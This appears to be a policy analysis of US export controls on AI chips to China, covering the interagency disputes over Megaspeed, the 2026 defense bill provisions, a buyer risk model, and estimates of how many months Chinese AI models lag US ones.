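Bargaining can weaken a control without changing its text. By November 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had gone more than a year without adding a company to its Entity List, according to *Scoop*, an Axios report (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The report's sources said Lutnick had resisted action against Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of smuggling, because he feared escalating the trade war.

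The same sources said that at a meeting in the White House Situation Room two days after the midterm elections, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked Lutnick why Megaspeed wasn't on the list, and Lutnick replied that he would look into it. The Commerce Department said this conversation never took place. The New York Times reported that Kessler had stopped an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened, but a person familiar with the investigation denied to the Associated Press that Nvidia had intervened.

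Bessent publicly confirmed the disagreement between the departments. Catalini and Rugaber (2026), in *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, quote a November 13 television interview in which he said that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted to list Megaspeed for months, but that Commerce "has the pen". BIS listed the company 10 days later.

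Treasury Secretary Bessent also said Trump had made it very clear that China should get no Nvidia chips "above H100s". That conflicted with the January rule, which followed Trump's own announcement and had opened a way to sell China the H200, a better chip than the H100.

The November rule came out of this dispute. BIS issued it but stated that it had been ordered and written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. This shows that the White House can get around a reluctant agency. But BIS still handles the license applications, so officials who did not write the rule will decide much of what it means in practice.

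### Congress, laboratories and scandal

Congress has mostly pushed for tighter controls. Lawmakers can attach them to the annual defense bill, which nearly always passes.

In 2025 the Senate added the GAIN AI Act to its version of the annual defense bill. The act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it, with support from the White House, and Congress dropped it. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the House's final version of the 2026 bill, by contrast, contains the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. As of December 9, both chambers still had to pass the bill and Trump had to sign it, but lawmakers expected votes within days.

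The AI OVERWATCH Act, sponsored in the Senate by Indiana Republican Jim Banks, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The H200 is weaker than a Blackwell, so the ban would leave the January rule in place. The bill would mainly shift control over Blackwell sales from the executive branch to Congress. BIS can loosen its own rules overnight, but the president couldn't offer China Blackwells at a summit if a law forbade it. If the bill passes this month, the ban will last until at least mid-2028, when Blackwells will be about four years old and Nvidia may be asking to sell them as outdated.

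Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, have drawn scrutiny to how the controls are enforced. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies evade the controls. Singapore police said they were also investigating the company. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips were diverted.

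Support for tighter controls predated the scandal. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that Banks had put his bill into the Senate's version of the defense bill by July. Leading Senate Democrats were pressing Trump on chip controls in September, when Xi visited Washington. The change was in the position of Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Banking Committee. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) cites a Politico report that he backed the chip bills for the first time on the day of the hearing. His approval let negotiators include them in the defense bill.

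Public opinion leans the same way. In a survey for the Ronald Reagan Institute, 57 percent of Americans supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36 percent opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). However, few people are likely to base their vote on the issue. A scandal matters because it briefly brings television coverage to an obscure policy and gives the public someone to blame, but the attention may fade before officials have to enforce the new laws.

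Some AI companies constantly lobby for controls, and Anthropic has been the most outspoken. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Amazon and Microsoft, two of Nvidia's largest customers, backed the GAIN AI Act in 2025. But Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the same year that he didn't expect export controls to work.

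These American laboratories also have a commercial interest in the controls, because they compete with Chinese buyers for scarce chips and with Chinese models for customers. Nvidia's losses from the controls are partly gains for these laboratories, which buy its chips. The controls therefore have some rich defenders as well as rich opponents, though this doesn't make the laboratories' security arguments wrong.

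### What reversals do to a buyer's sense of risk

From April 2025 to November 2026, the United States made a major change to these rules about every two and a half months.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | License requirement stops H20 sales to China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | BIS stops enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| May 2025 | Restrictions on chip-design software for China | Tighter |
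| July 2025 | Software and H20 sales allowed again | Looser |
| September 2025 | Blacklist extended to companies that listed firms own | Tighter |
| November 2025 | That extension suspended | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule and licenses for five more countries | Tighter |

Half of these changes loosened the rules, but buyers still can't predict which rules will apply over the life of a data center contract, which may run five to seven years in Southeast Asia. Malaysian operators faced the prospect of a national cap in January 2025, saw it dropped in May, and needed licenses again 18 months later. A company that ordered chips while the rules were looser could not be sure they would stay that way until delivery.

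In the cost model, a looser rule can still drive a buyer away. The buyer in the first case of the worked example would lose $400 million in a cut-off. Suppose a new rule saves it $10 million a year in compliance costs. A rise of 2.5 percentage points in the perceived annual chance of a cut-off cancels that saving (2.5% × $400m = $10m). If the reversals convince the buyer that the annual chance is 20 percent instead of 5, staying costs $85 million a year and leaving costs $80 million, so the buyer leaves.

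But frequent reversals may also make each cut-off shorter, which would reduce the buyer's loss. The H20 ban lasted three months. If the buyer expects Washington to drop a ban quickly, its loss might be $100 million instead of $400 million. A 20 percent risk would then mean an expected loss of $20 million, the same as the original 5 percent risk of losing $400 million.

That expectation is more reasonable for some countries than for others. China got restrictions lifted because it could withhold rare earths, and the Gulf states had money to invest in the United States. A Malaysian or Brazilian operator has much less leverage, so it has to take the risk of a long cut-off seriously. It may also see that Washington sometimes gives better treatment to a rival that can retaliate than to a partner that can't.

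Chinese companies seem to worry about this risk less than their government does. Even after the H20 ban, ByteDance planned to spend billions on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Washington allowed it. A company can use chips while the supply lasts and earn back much of their cost, but Beijing has to consider what would happen if the whole industry lost its supply at once. The reversals therefore had the most influence on Beijing, which can overrule companies' buying decisions.

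## China's AI progress against US expectations

Harithas's last condition for the partition to survive was that China's AI industry develop more slowly than Washington expected. This condition is hard to test because officials have rarely said how large a lead they expected.

### What Washington expected

In September 2022, three weeks before the first controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the United States was a couple of years ahead of China and would not let it catch up. By June 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, thought China was perhaps three to six months behind. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because Raimondo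 was talking about chips as well as models, but a lead of a few months is less than the policy aimed for.

According to Goujon and colleagues, BIS officials believed in early 2025 that Chinese developers would become less competitive as better American chips widened the gap in compute. The first big test of this view would be Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which was due to dominate data centers outside China by 2026.

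Goujon and colleagues also found five assumptions in US policy. The second column judges how each has fared.

| Assumption in February 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Controls will hold back Chinese chipmaking and widen the US hardware lead | Mostly held |
| Chinese AI competition will stay largely inside China | Held for chips, failed for models |
| Other countries will depend on the US stack, so Washington can set conditions | Held so far for chips |
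| US developers can protect their investments from imitators | Failed until at least mid-2026 |
| AI will require a huge increase in power supply | Holding, though chips and models became more efficient |

The assumption about hardware has proved most accurate. Huawei's 2026 output provides less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. The best American chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in 2025, and McGuire expects that ratio to grow to 17 by 2027.

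US policymakers expected Chinese competition to remain within China because domestic orders would leave SMIC little capacity to make chips for Huawei to export. They were right about chips, but anyone can download a published model, and foreign developers began using DeepSeek's R1 within weeks of its release in January 2025.

R1 also undermined the idea that US developers could protect their investments. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and four months later DeepSeek released a comparable one at about 4 percent of the price. Nebius, a cloud company outside China, sold access to R1 for only slightly more than DeepSeek did. Goujon and colleagues concluded that the low price came largely from efficient design rather than selling at a loss.

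Spending rose even though some investors thought such efficiency would reduce the need for data centers and power. IEEE ComSoc's *China’s open source AI models to capture a larger share* (2026) cites forecasts that the largest, mostly American, cloud companies would invest more than $520 billion in 2026, up from about $400 billion in 2025. China's major internet platforms spent about $57 billion in 2025.

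### How to measure a lag

China's lag is the number of months between the release of a US model and that of a Chinese model that performs equally well. Two models rarely tie, so the lag depends on which US model the analyst picks. If one US model scores 148 in January, another scores 155 in April, and a Chinese model scores 150 in July, the lag is six months measured from the weaker US model and three months from the stronger one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to each country's results, which would give a lag of about five months here but can hide a sudden jump.

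The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, combines many tests into one scale. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek's V4 Pro an ability score of 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. CAISI put the lag at about eight months because V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that much earlier.

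Others have made their own estimates. IEEE ComSoc reports Epoch AI's average, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* covers the work of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports a figure from internal discussions at DeepSeek.

| Estimate by | Covers | Lag |
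|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average, as of January 2026 | About 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | Zhipu's GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Open-weight models | 4 months |
| DeepSeek researchers | October 2026 | 3 to 6 months |

The rows differ partly because they use different tests, so the table alone can't show a trend. UK AISI's series is better evidence. It put the lag at 6 to 10 months at the start of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag fell briefly when R1 came out and then rose again. China most likely narrowed the lag by a few months between early 2025 and mid-2026, with setbacks along the way.

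Some analysts measure the gap in percent. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed US models by 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent. The percentage gap shrinks as both countries' models approach the top score on a test. If a US model scores 90 out of 100 and a Chinese one scores 87, the gap is about 3 percent, but the Chinese model makes 30 percent more mistakes.

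### Why benchmarks can flatter followers

Developers choose which results to publish. V4 was about two months behind the leading US models on the tests DeepSeek selected, compared with eight months on CAISI's. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing any results, and some were private, so DeepSeek couldn't have trained V4 on those questions.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much the choice of test matters. The table compares GLM-5.2's scores, in percent, with those of two US models.

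| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced high school mathematics (SMT 2025) | 98 | 99 | 95 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| Fixing known software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 75 | 81 | 90 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 42 | 78 | 80 |
| Building software exploits (ExploitBench) | 21 | 41 | 57 |

In mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored higher than Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but the test was too easy to show which model was better. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored about half as high as either US model. Leaked questions may explain part of the difference between these results, but ExploitBench is public and also shows a large gap. A test's difficulty therefore probably matters at least as much as whether its questions are secret.

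CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, as BIS does, and outsiders can't check its private tests. But UK AISI's results support the same conclusion. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI found GLM-5.2 trailed by 4.3 months on narrow hacking tasks and by almost 7 months on a simulated attack with many consecutive steps. Long tasks are closer to the work companies want AI agents to do.

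Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, produced the widest disagreement. It ranked behind only the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models on Artificial Analysis's index. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, responded with a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. A week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated network attack, while the best US models completed 28.5. K3 did not take full control of its target in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the best models did so in an average of 20. The assessment covered only hacking, so K3 could be much closer to the best models in other fields.

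### What public models leave out

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, warned that the gap may actually be widening because US companies have many models they haven't released, as eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports. The adjustment is simple:

gap between best models = gap between released models + US delay before release − Chinese delay before release

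If released Chinese models trail released US models by five months, and US laboratories hold their models back for four months while Chinese laboratories hold theirs back for one, then the best models, including unreleased ones, are eight months apart. Nobody outside the companies knows the real delays. But Anthropic had an internal model in September 2026 that outscored the strongest model it was selling in December, so the US delay is more than zero.

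A lag in months also doesn't show how many people a developer can serve. After R1 made DeepSeek's app popular worldwide, the app's growth soon stalled because the company had too little compute for the new users. The lag doesn't measure the gap in ability between models either. If US progress speeds up, a Chinese developer can stay six months behind while the gap between the two countries' models grows.

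### Did better chips widen the gap?

BIS's prediction about Blackwell had not come true by mid-2026. American companies had installed huge numbers of the new chips, yet Chinese models were closer to American ones than they had been in early 2025.

The prediction didn't get a fair test, because Chinese developers used Blackwells too. Parekh, citing The Information, writes that most of Moonshot's Nvidia chips were in data centers outside China and were vital for training K3. US officials say DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Blackwells, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. DeepSeek hasn't said which chips it used. Distillation also helped Chinese developers keep up. The narrow gap is therefore good evidence that they got around the controls, but much weaker evidence that chips don't matter.

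### What Chinese developers say about compute

Chinese developers complained of limited compute well before the November 2026 rule. Justin Lin, who led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American companies were putting "massive compute" into research while his side was "stretched thin" (Egypt Independent).

The complaints became more specific after the rule. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that reduced access could delay a future version of its Hunyuan model and that the rule "sets everyone back in China" (Kok, Yew and Ng, *Jensen Huang is back*, 2026). Alibaba's chief executive said a day later that the company might scale back its long-term target for data centers. Alibaba expects slower cloud growth over the coming year and a return to its earlier pace in 2028 (EconoTimes, *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten*, 2026).

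The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with two smaller companies, Zhipu and Moonshot. Zhipu missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because US companies had become better at blocking distillation. The new rule could delay the model's release until early 2027 or later. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

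Executives have some reason to exaggerate a shortage, since it can excuse a late model and support requests for help from Beijing. But Tencent and Alibaba told investors about their shortages, and bad news can hurt a listed company's share price. The claims about Zhipu and Moonshot come from anonymous sources and are mostly predictions.

### Will the gap widen through 2027?

*US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites a CNBC report that tighter chip access and limits on distillation could widen the AI gap between the US and China through 2027. DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that the gap could reach nine months if US companies shut off distillation completely.

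The loss of rented chips would add to that. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, an advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centers supply roughly 30 percent of Chinese companies' AI compute. The delay formula used earlier gives a rough idea of what losing it would mean:

added delay in years = ln(1 ÷ 0.7) ÷ ln(g)

If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the loss adds 2.4 months. If it improves threefold, the loss adds 3.9 months. The full effect could be larger, because Chinese companies were also counting on growth in their overseas compute. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that this compute would rise from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

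Slower releases would also widen the gap. A company's flagship model is three months old on average if it releases a major model every six months, and six months old if it releases one every year. Such a slowdown would therefore put Moonshot about three months further behind on average, even if each new model were as close to the frontier as K3 was.

Other chips can't easily make up the shortfall. Kok and colleagues report that Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China, and that Beijing had earlier withheld approval for about 600,000 of them to enter from Hong Kong. SMIC is running at 98 percent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, expects Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu to cope best because they own data centers in China. Startups such as Moonshot and MiniMax may have to rent from these rivals.

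Those who expect a smaller effect point to how Chinese laboratories handled past shortages. Hugging Face argues that scarce compute probably encouraged several of DeepSeek's advances, including a way to use less memory for long conversations and a less compute-intensive method of reinforcement learning that American laboratories also adopted. Zhipu may be repeating the pattern. While GLM-5.5 was delayed, the company released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to Zhipu, performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion.

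Most of the Chinese analysts Tao quotes don't predict that China will catch up at the frontier. Xiang Ligang, a telecom expert, said the gap "could persist for quite some time" but that China could match or beat the United States in making practical AI affordable. Kyle Chan, a researcher who testified before the House committee on China, said that Chinese policymakers mainly want to use AI throughout the economy and aren't trying to be first to build human-level AI.

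The gap seems more likely to widen than to narrow in 2027, because the rule and the crackdown on distillation affect the same companies at the same time. Its size is very uncertain. Existing data centers have until February to get licenses, US laboratories may fail to stop distillation, and some Chinese customers may hide behind other companies. Chinese chips could also start to close the gap again after 2027 if DeepSeek manages to train V5 on them.

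### Chinese models outside China

Chinese models can win users without being the best in the world. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes China's approach as a different theory of leadership, in which wide adoption and steady improvement matter more than a single breakthrough. Most leading Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights and charge much less for access than American companies do. CAISI found that V4 cost less to run than the most comparable US model on five of seven tests, but up to 41 percent more on the other two.

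Many users of Chinese open weight models are American. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. They found that startups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, capable and easy to customize. The chairs called this a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

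According to Parekh, Chinese models also led usage in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that sells developers access to many companies' models. Its customers can switch models easily and probably care more about price than most businesses do, so usage there may overstate China's share of the whole market.

The United States can lose influence over AI models while keeping control of chips. If a company in Brazil runs Alibaba's Qwen model on Nvidia hardware in an American cloud, Washington can still restrict the chips, and Nvidia still earns money. But OpenAI and Anthropic have lost a customer. The company's engineers learn to work with Qwen, and Alibaba's decisions affect what the model will and won't discuss. Washington also can't recall a copy that the company has already downloaded.

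So far this hasn't weakened the partition much, because most foreign users of Chinese models still need American chips. Cheap models may even increase chip sales by encouraging more companies to use AI. But a company's choice of model could later influence its choice of chip, which is a danger for Washington. A company that already runs DeepSeek can move to Huawei hardware with much less work than one that depends on an American model, because DeepSeek and Huawei have already adapted the software. That would lower the switching cost in the cost model, but only where Huawei has chips to sell.

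Foreign users have adopted Chinese models because the models are low-priced and have stayed close to the frontier. Chinese laboratories have kept them there by using American chips and the outputs of American models. If the new restrictions slow the laboratories, some of those users may return to American models.

The US government has considered acting directly against Chinese models. After K3's release, Trump threatened to block American access to them, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). CNA's *Chinese AI models at the centre of growing divide in Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent questioned whether Chinese developers were "using stolen materials". A ban would protect American developers at home but do little to stop data centers in other countries, such as Brazil, from running Chinese models.

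### How surprises change policy

In August 2023, while Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced processor. The research firm TechInsights took one apart and found that SMIC had made the chip with a 7-nanometer process. Critics took this as proof that the controls had failed. Supporters replied that the controls had too many gaps, since SMIC had relied on foreign machines.

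Raimondo told Congress that she had no evidence that China could make such chips at scale. Goujon and colleagues write that the phone caused panic in Washington and made the Biden administration more eager to tighten the controls. BIS tightened them that October, though it had begun preparing the changes before the phone appeared.

Each side was partly right about what came next. SMIC did reach large volumes, and Huawei is making about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. But the controls on machines held back SMIC's technology. Huawei's next premium phone, the Mate 70 Pro, had only a slightly better processor, despite rumors of a 5-nanometer one.

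DeepSeek released R1 a week after the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule. Critics of the controls argued that DeepSeek had matched OpenAI with limited compute, so restricting chips was pointless. Supporters answered that DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia chips bought before BIS closed a gap in its rules, and that the company itself called the chip shortage a serious obstacle.

This time the US both tightened and loosened its controls. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025, as Goujon and colleagues had expected, and allowed them again in July. That month it also ordered CAISI to evaluate Chinese models (NIST). The surprise made China's AI progress a more urgent subject but did not settle how the US should respond. K3 revived the argument in July 2026, when *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described American AI policy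 as being at a crossroads.

The two interpretations do make different predictions.

| Interpretation | Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Controls fail | Chinese models keep closing the gap | Held until at least mid-2026 |
| Controls fail | Better algorithms make large amounts of compute unnecessary | Failed |
| Controls fail | Controls create a strong Chinese chip industry | Higher sales, but output still far below Nvidia's |
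| Controls must tighten | The US hardware lead grows | Held |
| Controls must tighten | The gap between models grows as US chips improve | Failed by mid-2026, while Chinese developers still had access to Blackwells |
| Controls must tighten | Closing the gaps in the rules slows Chinese developers | Early signs of delay since November 2026 |

Supporters of the controls can attribute any strong Chinese model to another leak, and critics can call any delay a temporary setback on the way to self-reliance. The next year should make both explanations harder to defend. If US companies and BIS cut off most distillation and rented chips, and new Chinese models are still within six months of American ones on private tests at the end of 2027, leaks will no longer be a good explanation. If the lag has grown to a year, it will be hard to argue that Chinese developers can make up for lost compute with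 better algorithms.
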